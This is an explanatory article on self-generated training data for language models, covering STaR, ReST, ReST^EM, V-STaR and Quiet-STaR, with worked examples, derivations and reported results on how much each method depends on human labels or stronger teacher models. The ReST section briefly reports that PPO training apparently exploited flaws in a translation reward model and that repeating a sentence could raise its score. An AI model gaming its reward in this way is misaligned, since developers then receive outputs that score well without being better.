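# Bootstrapped reasoning data: STaR, ReST and WizardLM, and how much they depend on stronger teacher models

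## What is bootstrapped training data, and where can a stronger model enter it?

Bootstrapped training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a model, often the same one. The developers start from seed data, a small stock of existing questions and examples, and repeatedly add the model's outputs to it. Well-known examples include STaR, which trains a model on its own worked solutions; ReST, which retrains a model on its highest-scoring outputs; and WizardLM, which has a model rewrite simple instructions into harder ones. People often call such data "self-generated", though it can involve a good deal of outside help. The amount of help differs a lot between procedures.

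### How a language model learns to answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its general ability comes from pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that really comes next. The network learns grammar, facts and patterns of code this way, but at this stage it only continues text. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about Germany and Italy.

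Supervised fine-tuning trains this text-continuing model to answer questions. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data is a much smaller collection of questions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the loss. The model therefore learns whatever the responses contain, and somebody has to supply them. Human-made data is expensive. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer et al., 2026) cites a mathematics corpus that took about 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps.

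Models learn mathematics better when the training data includes a rationale, the written reasoning steps that come before the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 human-written grade-school problems, and fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on it. The model got 20.6% of the test problems right when trained on worked solutions, but only 5.2% when trained on final answers alone.

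Bootstrapping also depends on sampling, which means putting the same question to a language model many times and collecting different outputs. This is possible because the model produces probabilities rather than one fixed text. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model departs from its most likely token, so a higher temperature gives more varied outputs.

### The loop on one problem

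Take an invented problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. She sells 15 rolls and then bakes 3 more. How many rolls does she have? The correct answer is 12. Suppose a model produces these four solutions:

| Sampled rationale | Answer | What happened | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | Sound reasoning | Yes |
| 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9 | 9 | Leaves out the last 3 rolls | No |
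| 4 × 6 = 26; 26 − 15 = 11; 11 + 3 = 14 | 14 | Multiplication slip | No |
| 15 − 3 = 12 | 12 | Ignores the trays entirely | Yes |

A verifier selects the solutions that are good enough to train on. It can be an answer key (a list of known correct answers), a program or another model. The answer key in this example keeps the first and fourth solutions. The fourth is a false positive, because its reasoning is wrong and its answer is right only by luck. The baker's stock fell by 12 rolls, and 12 also happens to be the number left. Cobbe and colleagues had the same problem when they labelled solutions by final answer alone.

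The developers then fine-tune the model on the question and the two surviving solutions. They do this for thousands of problems at once, then use the retrained model to sample new solutions to the same questions. If the retraining worked, the model now produces a correct solution to some problems that it failed in all four earlier attempts, and those solutions join the next training set.

Many tasks, such as writing a polite email, have no answer key. For these, developers often use a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, usually on human judgements of which of two replies is better. The rule for selecting among the scored outputs also affects which prompts stay in the training set. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through a toy case with five prompts and four scored outputs for each. Keeping the best output per prompt gives every prompt one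 training example. Keeping the five best outputs overall gives the third prompt two examples and the fifth none, so the fifth prompt drops out of the training set even though the model answered it.

How much can a loop like this find? The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. If each sample independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

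$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that plugging an estimate of it into this formula gives a biased result. They instead draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains a correct one:

$$1-\frac{n-c}{n}\cdot\frac{n-c-1}{n-1}\cdots\frac{n-c-k+1}{n-k+1}.$$

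The product is the chance that all $k$ picks are failures, and the score for a test set is the average over its problems.

For the baker's problem, $n=4$, and grading by the answer key gives $c=2$. Four solutions make six possible pairs, and only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6. A person who read the reasoning would count $c=1$ and get 1/2, so pass@k is only as reliable as the check used to count correct solutions. It also requires the samples to be separate attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition because evaluators violate it when they treat the test cases of one submission as attempts.

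Repeated sampling can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems, with unit tests (small automatic checks of whether a program behaves correctly) as the verifier. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, so by the first formula, a hundred independent tries would succeed about 39% of the time. A model can therefore produce training data better than its typical output, because the verifier keeps each success and discards the failures, which for this problem average 199 per success. If $p$ is zero, no amount of sampling produces a correct answer to train on.

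### Self-training and distillation

Self-training means training a model on solutions it wrote itself. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The fine-tuning step can be identical in both cases, but the training text reflects the model's own ability in self-training and the teacher's ability in distillation.

The name distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which set out to compress a large, slow network into a small, fast one. They trained the small network to match the probabilities that the large one assigned to all the possible answers. These probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone, such as that a particular handwritten 2 looks rather like a 3. On a standard test of digit recognition, the large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146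 when trained without the large network's probabilities and 74 when trained with them as an extra target. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for other digits. After they corrected a single setting, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

The idea of distillation is older than its name, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists "model compression", from 2006, as a related idea. For language models, the key step came in 2016, when Kim and Rush trained a student model on whole sequences that a teacher model wrote. Lambert notes that people now use "distillation" loosely to mean training a smaller model on a stronger model's text. An external teacher is any model, other than the one being trained, that writes questions, writes solutions or judges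 them.

Self-training with a filter descends from a different method, expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced on the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes a move immediately. A slower search program, the expert, simulates 10,000 continuations from the same position and usually finds a better move. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then steers the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

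Most of the improvement came from using a trained network to guide the search. Guided search beat plain search in 97% of games, while plain search with twice the simulations won only 56%. In each round, the new apprentice can at best match the expert it copies, so progress depends on the expert staying stronger than the apprentice. Even so, the final program began with no human games and defeated MoHex 1.0, the most recent champion program available to the public. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, also trains its network on the results of a search that the network guides.

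The improvement came from extra computation, not from a stronger player, and the rules of the game determined who had won. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) names expert iteration as an inspiration. In *STaR*, sampling many solutions replaces the search, and the answer key replaces the rules. The parallel is only partial, because the rules of Hex can settle any game, while an answer key covers only questions that somebody has already solved and does not get better as the model improves.

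### Where outside help can come in

The quality of bootstrapped data may come from something other than the model itself through four parts of the procedure: the questions, the solutions, the judgement of those solutions, and the starting model.

The questions determine what the model practises. People may write them, as they did for GSM8K, or the model itself or a stronger model may generate them. WizardLM, for example, starts from a small set of human-written instructions and has ChatGPT make them more complex, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026). A stronger model's contribution to the questions is easy to overlook because fine-tuning usually trains only on the responses, but it matters because a model given only easy questions soon runs out of things to learn.

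The clearest case of distillation is when a stronger model writes the solutions. This is very common, and Lambert judges that stronger models now write better responses than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

The judge shapes all of the training text even if it writes none of it. An answer key or a set of unit tests brings in human knowledge without any teacher model, while a strong model that grades outputs brings in its own preferences and blind spots. Model judges are attractive mostly because they are cheaper than human ones. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on the same subject, puts one human preference label at between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI label at under a cent. The risk is that selection favors outputs that the judge mistakenly rates highly. When Cobbe and colleagues used a trained model to pick the best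 of many solutions, results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, probably because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the model scores highly.

A stronger model can also enter through the starting model, where its help is hardest to see. Microsoft trained its small programming model Phi-1 on filtered code from the web and just under a billion tokens of tutorials and exercises written by GPT-3.5, according to Yang and colleagues. If someone then trained Phi-1 on its own solutions, keeping those that matched an answer key, the loop would have no teacher and every solution would count as self-generated. But part of the ability behind those solutions would still come from GPT-3.5. Sick and colleagues' method removes about as much outside material as a loop can, since the model writes both questions and answers from topic names alone, but they concede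 that it "can only amplify existing knowledge".

"Self-generated" may therefore describe only the solutions. In STaR, the model writes its own rationales, but the questions and correct answers come from an existing dataset. Yang and colleagues require "self-improvement" to run without continuous human supervision, but they explicitly allow it to use teacher models and reward models. That is a reasonable definition of automation, but a method that meets it can still depend on stronger models. Sick and colleagues find that in the methods that preceded theirs, outside supervision was "relocated rather than removed".

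### Why it matters whether a teacher is necessary

If good bootstrapped data requires a stronger teacher, then bootstrapping can cheaply bring weaker models closer to the best one, but it can't improve the best one. As Lambert points out, developers at the frontier have no stronger model to distill from. A student is not strictly limited to its teacher's level. Yang and colleagues report that Phi-4, a later relative of Phi-1 that trained heavily on text from GPT-4, matched or beat GPT-4 on some reasoning tests. But slightly surpassing a teacher on some tests is far from continuing to improve without one, as expert iteration did in Hex.

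The other concern is that the student can inherit the teacher's errors. Hinton and colleagues valued distillation because it trains the student to generalise in the same way as the teacher, but that includes the cases where the teacher generalises badly. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human preference labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. Collecting more data from the same teacher does not fix this, because noise tends to average out over a large dataset but bias does not. An independent check can catch some of the errors. The answer key would have rejected the baker solutions ending in 9 and 14 whichever model had written them, but it would also have accepted "15 − 3 = 12" from even the strongest teacher, because it checks only the final answer.

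## How does STaR make a model learn from its own reasoning?

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, suits the common situation where a developer has thousands of questions with known answers but almost no written rationales to train on. Zelikman and colleagues have the model write the rationales itself, then use the known answers to decide which ones to keep.

### One round of the algorithm

STaR needs a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with answers, and a handful of example questions with human-written rationales. Each round has five steps.

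1. Place the worked examples in front of a question from the dataset and let the model continue the text. This is few-shot prompting. A language model tends to continue a pattern, so it writes a rationale and then an answer, as the examples do. STaR takes one solution per question and always picks the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding.
2. Compare the model's answer with the answer key, and keep the solution if they match.
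3. For each question that the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask for a rationale again. This step is rationalization. Keep the new solution if it ends in the marked answer.
4. Delete the hint from the stored example, so that the rationale follows the plain question as if the model had found it unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the solutions from steps 2 and 3, and start the next round with the result.

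The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

One example question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five options that include "mouth", "fruit market" and "grocery cart". During rationalization, STaR adds the word CORRECT after "grocery cart". The model then only has to write a rationale that connects the question to a known answer, which is easier than finding the answer. Without this step the loop eventually stalls, because the model gets no training text from the questions it fails.

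In step 5, Zelikman and colleagues discard the weights from the previous round to avoid overfitting. The earlier round still has an effect because its model wrote the new training data. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several successors that keep training the same model from round to round, and others that go back to the base model as STaR does.

### The filter as a reward

The procedure looks like a recipe, but it approximates a standard objective from reinforcement learning. Let $x_i$ be a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $p_M(r,a\mid x_i)$ the probability that model $M$ responds with rationale $r$ and final answer $a$. The expected number of correct answers over the dataset is

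$$J(M)=\sum_i\sum_{r,a} p_M(r,a\mid x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a=y_i].$$

The inner sum runs over every rationale and answer that the model could write, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[a=y_i]$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Only the probability depends on the model's parameters, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(M)=\sum_i\sum_{r,a} p_M(r,a\mid x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a=y_i]\,\nabla\log p_M(r,a\mid x_i).$$

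The factor $\nabla\log p_M$ is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that solution would push the parameters. The indicator multiplies it by one if the solution is correct and by zero if it is wrong. Sampling accounts for the factor $p_M$, because more probable solutions appear more often. Discarding the wrong solutions and fine-tuning on the rest therefore has the same effect as multiplying by the indicator, so the filter counts as a reward.

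For the baker's problem, the four sampled solutions get weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1. If all four had been wrong, every term would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, which rationalization is meant to prevent. The rationale $r$ does not appear inside the indicator, so "15 − 3 = 12" gets as much weight as the sound solution.

STaR only approximates this gradient. It generates one solution per question with greedy decoding instead of averaging over many, which reduces noise but may bias which rationales the model explores. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of solutions. Rationalization departs further from the gradient because it samples rationales from $p(r\mid x,y)$, where the model sees the answer as a hint, instead of from $p(r\mid x)$, as the objective requires. A strict correction would weight each of these rationales by the ratio of its probability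 without the hint to its probability with the hint, but STaR trains on them all at full weight.

### Results with GPT-J

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Two of their three tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
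| GPT-J, few-shot with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% | – |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size. The figures are probably a little high, since they come from the best results on the development questions. They also depended on keeping the human-written examples in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as during sampling. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of fine-tuning, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization, barely above the model trained on answers alone, and 69.9% with rationalization.

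Rationalization helped indirectly, by improving the model's ability to solve questions without a hint. In the final round, rationalized solutions covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the model solved 78.2% without a hint, compared with 69.7% in the run without rationalization. Some of what the model learned from hinted questions evidently carried over to others.

The GSM8K results are less impressive. STaR nearly doubled the score of answer-only training, but it found usable solutions to just 28.7% of the training problems, and rationalization supplied 0.5%, or about 37 problems. Cobbe and colleagues' model of similar size gained about 15 points over answer-only training when trained on human-written solutions, compared with 5 for STaR. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it suggests that GPT-J's own rationales helped about a third as much as human ones.

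The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the rationale recording each column sum and carry. STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. Few-shot accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. Without rationalization, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training.

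These scores are now only of historical interest. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B, a 2023 model about the size of GPT-J, reason step by step through a sample of GSM8K problems, and took the most common of eight answers to each. It got 40.6% right before any extra training. By early 2025, researchers were testing the leading models on harder problems. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) judged in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-4o and Claude already largely solved the three easiest levels of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

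### False positives

STaR assumes that rationales ending in correct answers are better than those ending in wrong ones. That is true on average, but on a multiple-choice test it leaves a lot of bad reasoning in the data. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of five-choice questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the other 70%. One guess in five succeeds, so the filter keeps

$$0.30 + 0.70\times\tfrac{1}{5} = 0.44$$

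of the rationales. Of these, $0.14/0.44$, or about 32%, are unsound. Nearly a third of the training set then consists of reasoning that had nothing to do with the right answer.

The share of unsound rationales depends heavily on how easy it is to be right by accident. With two options per question, the same model would produce a training set that is 54% unsound, which fits Zelikman and colleagues' warning that yes-or-no questions confound the method. Even with five options, the accidental success rate can be higher than one in five. They note that simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% on CommonsenseQA. At that rate, 41% of the kept rationales would be unsound.

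The calculation also gives a rough estimate for GPT-J's first round. If its few-shot score of 36.6% came only from sound reasoning and blind guessing, it reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions, and 43% of the rationales that passed the filter were unsound. The same calculation for the final score of 72.5% puts the unsound share at only 9%, which is almost certainly too low. GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers with no reasoning at all, so it could often answer correctly without relying on its rationale.

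Zelikman and colleagues give examples of bad rationales that reached correct answers. Many simply restate the question as a requirement and assert that the chosen option meets it. Others give a true but irrelevant fact. For example, when the question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model generated the rationale that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". On GSM8K, solutions with far fewer steps than the human ones usually reached the correct answer through mistakes that happened to cancel out, although a few were real shortcuts.

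There is some evidence that the rationales improved anyway. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and were 30% more likely to prefer the STaR version to the earlier one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human ones, but this is weak evidence of their quality, because the human rationales came from a crowdsourced dataset of very poor quality, in which one explained why fungus grows in caves by stating that rivers flow through valleys.

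Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalization with sampling each question several times at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7) to get more training data. The resulting models were consistently worse than those from STaR without rationalization. More random sampling made bad reasoning more likely to reach the right answer, and the written steps gradually turned into nonsense and learning stalled. With ten tries at a five-choice question, a model that only guesses gets at least one right answer 89% of the time, so most questions it doesn't understand end up in the training set.

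Rationalization has a similar problem, because the model can copy the answer from the hint. The chance of passing the filter without sound reasoning then rises from one in five to nearly one, so the filter removes very little. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the rationale argues that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at an airport, then concludes "train station", which was the hinted answer. The example comes from runs that included some hints in the training data to keep the model from getting worse at rationalizing.

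Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) preferred the opposite approach in *Beyond Human Data*. In preliminary experiments for ReST^EM, a related method, they found that rationalization substantially increased false positives, so they dropped it and sampled many solutions at a nonzero temperature. The strength of the starting model may explain the disagreement, though neither group tested this directly. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers, so extra samples mostly gave it more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. Singh and colleagues used the much stronger PaLM 2 models, which probably produced sound solutions more often.

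False positives also occur in far better models and on questions that are hard to guess. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the same indicator as in STaR's objective. The model was tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it produced at least one solution with both sound reasoning and a correct answer on 26.7% of problems. The score was 31.2 percentage points higher when only the answer had to be correct.

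With 1,024 attempts, a model could find the right answer by luck, since that many uniform guesses would hit a given number between 0 and 999 about 64% of the time. But luck is only part of the explanation. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. On AIME, 64 random guesses would cover only 6.4% of the possible answers. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many answers during pretraining. If so, an open-ended answer format offers less protection than the calculation for five-choice questions suggests.

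Stronger models less often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues gathered 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on bad reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, 4 by unsound reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 by unsound reasoning. These questions were chosen to provoke the error, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step and found that such false positives became more common as problems got harder. This complicates bootstrapping, because a model has most to learn from the hardest problems it can solve.

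Checking the reasoning as well as the answer reduces false positives. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score whole solutions against a list of criteria for each problem. Using it raised the share of AIME problems with a sound solution from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the one in training, wrote the criteria and graded the examples the reward model learned from. Mang and colleagues say they can't fully separate the benefit of the criteria from that of Gemini's ability. This remedy therefore relied on an external teacher, which STaR did not use.

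### What came from outside

STaR used no model stronger than GPT-J, which wrote every rationale in the training set. It kept only the rationales whose answers exactly matched the answer key. On CommonsenseQA, it started with about ten human rationales and generated roughly 8,400 training solutions.

People contributed much more through the answer key than through the rationales. They had written 9,741 training questions with answers for CommonsenseQA and 7,473 for GSM8K, and STaR used the answers both to filter solutions and as hints. Only the addition problems needed no human labelling, because a program can generate sums and work out the results. The human rationales also mattered, since accuracy fell to 60.9% when they were left out of fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues took them from earlier work on few-shot prompting, corrected a wrong answer and made the reasoning more explicit.

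The rest came from GPT-J's pretraining, which STaR depends on. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not bootstrap even on addition. The first round works only if few-shot accuracy is above chance, since otherwise the filter selects only lucky guesses. That accuracy can still be low, as GPT-J's was at first on two-digit sums. A developer whose model doesn't meet this threshold needs a better model or solutions from another source.

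### Learning from failures and from ordinary text

STaR discards every wrong solution, and on hard problems most of the model's solutions are wrong. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the wrong solutions to train a second model as a verifier. In each of three rounds, they sample 16 solutions per problem and check them with answer keys or unit tests. They add the correct ones to the training set for the model that writes solutions. The verifier trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. For a new question, the first model writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one.

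With Llama 2 models, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on code. Part of its advantage over STaR comes from using more computation at test time, because V-STaR chooses among 64 candidate solutions while STaR generates only one. V-STaR also beat a verifier that chose among the same 64 candidates but was trained on a single batch of solutions. When Hosseini and colleagues used V-STaR's verifier to select training solutions for the next round on a programming task, they saw no substantial gain.

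V-STaR uses more outside data than STaR does. On GSM8K, it starts from the full set of human-written solutions. It also has no protection against false positives, because its labels come from final answers. The baker's problem would give the verifier four training pairs, and one of them would teach it to prefer "15 − 3 = 12" to a solution that is correct until it leaves out the last three rolls.

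Quiet-STaR addresses a different limit, STaR's need for a set of questions with answers. It trains on ordinary web pages and uses the text itself as the answer key. After every token, the model writes several short rationales, which Zelikman and colleagues call thoughts, between special markers. A small added network then decides how much each thought should influence the prediction of the text that follows. The reward for thought $j$ is

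$$r_j=\log p_j-\log\bar p,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the next few real tokens after that thought, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the thoughts at the same position. Training makes thoughts with a positive reward more likely. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they ignored the negative rewards, which makes the method resemble STaR's filter again, with "better than average" in place of "correct".

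Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on mathematical web pages. Without training on the test tasks, its accuracy when answering directly rose from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 42.6% and 8.1%. The thoughts made little difference for most tokens and helped mainly with those that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

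Quiet-STaR takes a lot of compute because the model writes many hidden tokens for each visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove this overhead by training in stages that move from easier to harder reasoning, with a final stage of reinforcement learning that returns the model to ordinary next-token prediction. Quiet-STaR doesn't need an answer key or a stronger model, but it does need a large amount of human-written text, and predicting that text well is only an indirect test of whether the reasoning was good.

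## How does ReST retrain a model on its best outputs?

STaR needs a correct answer to check each solution against. Translation has no single correct answer, because a German sentence can be translated into English in many ways, some better than others. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the correct answer with a reward model, which scores every output. The language model then trains on its own highest-scoring outputs.

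### The Grow and Improve steps

ReST starts with a model that has already learned to translate from human examples. In the Grow step, this model writes many translations of each sentence in the training set. For IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset, Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 100 translations per sentence, about 16 million in total. The reward model scores each one between 0 and 1, and ReST adds the scored translations to the human ones.

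In the Improve step, developers discard outputs that score below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. They then raise the threshold, filter the same batch again and continue training on the remainder. Gulcehre and colleagues took their thresholds from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. After the last Improve step, the newest model generates the batch for the next Grow step.

Each Improve step minimises the loss

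$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\big[\mathbb{1}[R(x,y)>\tau]\cdot(-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x))\big],$$

where $D_g$ is the enlarged dataset, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for translating sentence $x$ as $y$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that translation. This is ordinary fine-tuning with a filter in front. The indicator does the same job as in STaR's objective, with "scores above $\tau$" in place of "ends in the right answer". The human translations have to pass the threshold too.

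Suppose six translations of one sentence score 0.42, 0.55, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.93, an average of 0.69. A threshold of 0.7 keeps three of them, with an average of 0.83. Raising it to 0.8 keeps two, with an average of 0.88, and 0.9 keeps only the best. A model that imitated the surviving translations perfectly would score higher after every step. But each step has less data than the one before, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate with each step.

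ReST trains on each batch several times because generating outputs with a large model takes a lot of time and compute. Online reinforcement learning methods, such as the widely used PPO, keep sampling new outputs from the updated model throughout training, while ReST samples only once per Grow step. Developers can also check the batch for problems before they train on it.

### Translation results

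The table gives average rewards on IWSLT 2014, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step without filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step and four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps and three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from selection. Training on the model's unfiltered translations added one point, while filtering the same batch with rising thresholds added seven. The fairest comparison with PPO is ReST's score of 77.8 before the second Grow step, because that step doubled the number of samples to 32 million and PPO used 24 million. PPO's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. This suggests PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward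 model. On a larger English-to-Chinese dataset, a second Grow step added only 0.8 points, compared with 5.3 here.

Gulcehre and colleagues also asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. The raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they rated one Grow step best, even though a second raised the reward further. The 83.1 in the table is therefore not evidence of better translations than the 77.8.

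The reward model was trained on human ratings of mostly good translations, and its scores for poor ones varied widely. It became less reliable as training moved the translation model away from the kind of text it produced at first. Repeating the sentence sometimes raised a translation's score. When the researchers sampled 200 translations and took the highest-scoring one, ReST reached a perfect reward of 1 and beat the human reference translations, a result that is hard to trust. Cobbe and colleagues' trained verifier had a similar weakness.

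### ReST^EM as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues applied the loop to mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of unit tests can give a reward of 1 or 0. They called their version ReST^EM because it is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the worked solution, since the dataset contains only the problem and a way to check whether a solution is correct.

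Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers problem $x$ with solution $y$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The model's chance of success is

$$P_\theta(x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The aim is to make $\log P_\theta(x)$ as large as possible, but nobody can add up all the solutions that a model might write. Expectation-maximization works on a simpler quantity that can never exceed it. Take any distribution $q(y\mid x)$ that gives some weight to every correct solution and none to the wrong ones. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

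$$\log P_\theta(x)=\log\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the lower bound, which is higher when $q$ is closer to the model's own distribution. The algorithm raises this bound in two alternating steps.

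The E-step keeps the model fixed and picks the best $q$, which is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{P_\theta(x)}.$$

This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Sampling solutions from the model and discarding the wrong ones draws from this distribution, so there is no need to calculate it. With this choice, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $P_\theta(x)$ for every correct solution, so the bound equals $\log P_\theta(x)$.

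The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and changes the model. Only the term $\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ depends on the model's parameters, so the M-step increases it by fine-tuning the model on the solutions that passed the filter. The bound equaled $\log P_\theta(x)$ before this step, so if the bound rises, the log of the success rate must rise at least as much.

In theory, then, no round can make the model worse on average. But the argument assumes exact steps and unlimited samples, covers only the training problems, and treats any solution the verifier accepts as correct. For example, if the model could write only the four solutions to the baker problem, each equally likely, $q$ would give half its weight to "15 − 3 = 12".

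ReST^EM differs from ReST in three ways. Its rewards are either 0 or 1, so every threshold between them keeps the same solutions, and there is only one Improve step per batch. Its training set contains no human-written solutions. Each round also fine-tunes the original base model instead of the latest one. In a direct comparison on code, returning to the base model made little difference on the training benchmark but gave substantially better results on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' programming test for Codex. STaR also returns to the base model, but ReST^EM samples many solutions per problem instead of one and gives no hints.

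### Results with PaLM 2

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. In each round they sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, easy problems would dominate the training set. In the derivation above, $q$ gives every solvable problem the same total weight, and the cap brings the data closer to that equal weighting.

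Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest. On APPS, the smaller model gained 5.6 points and the largest gained 6.4. The largest model gained slightly more even though it started from a higher score.

More rounds helped on MATH but not on APPS, where accuracy fell after the first round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets. Each round adds new solutions but no new problems, and APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH.

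Singh and colleagues compared several rounds with a single large batch, for which they sampled three times as many MATH solutions from the base model and trained once. The single batch gave 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. This is some evidence that an improved model produces better training data, but the 1.6-point difference between the single batch and three rounds is small, and they did not repeat the runs. In another of their experiments, accuracy fell slightly when they went from 2,000 training questions to 4,000, which they attributed to random variation.

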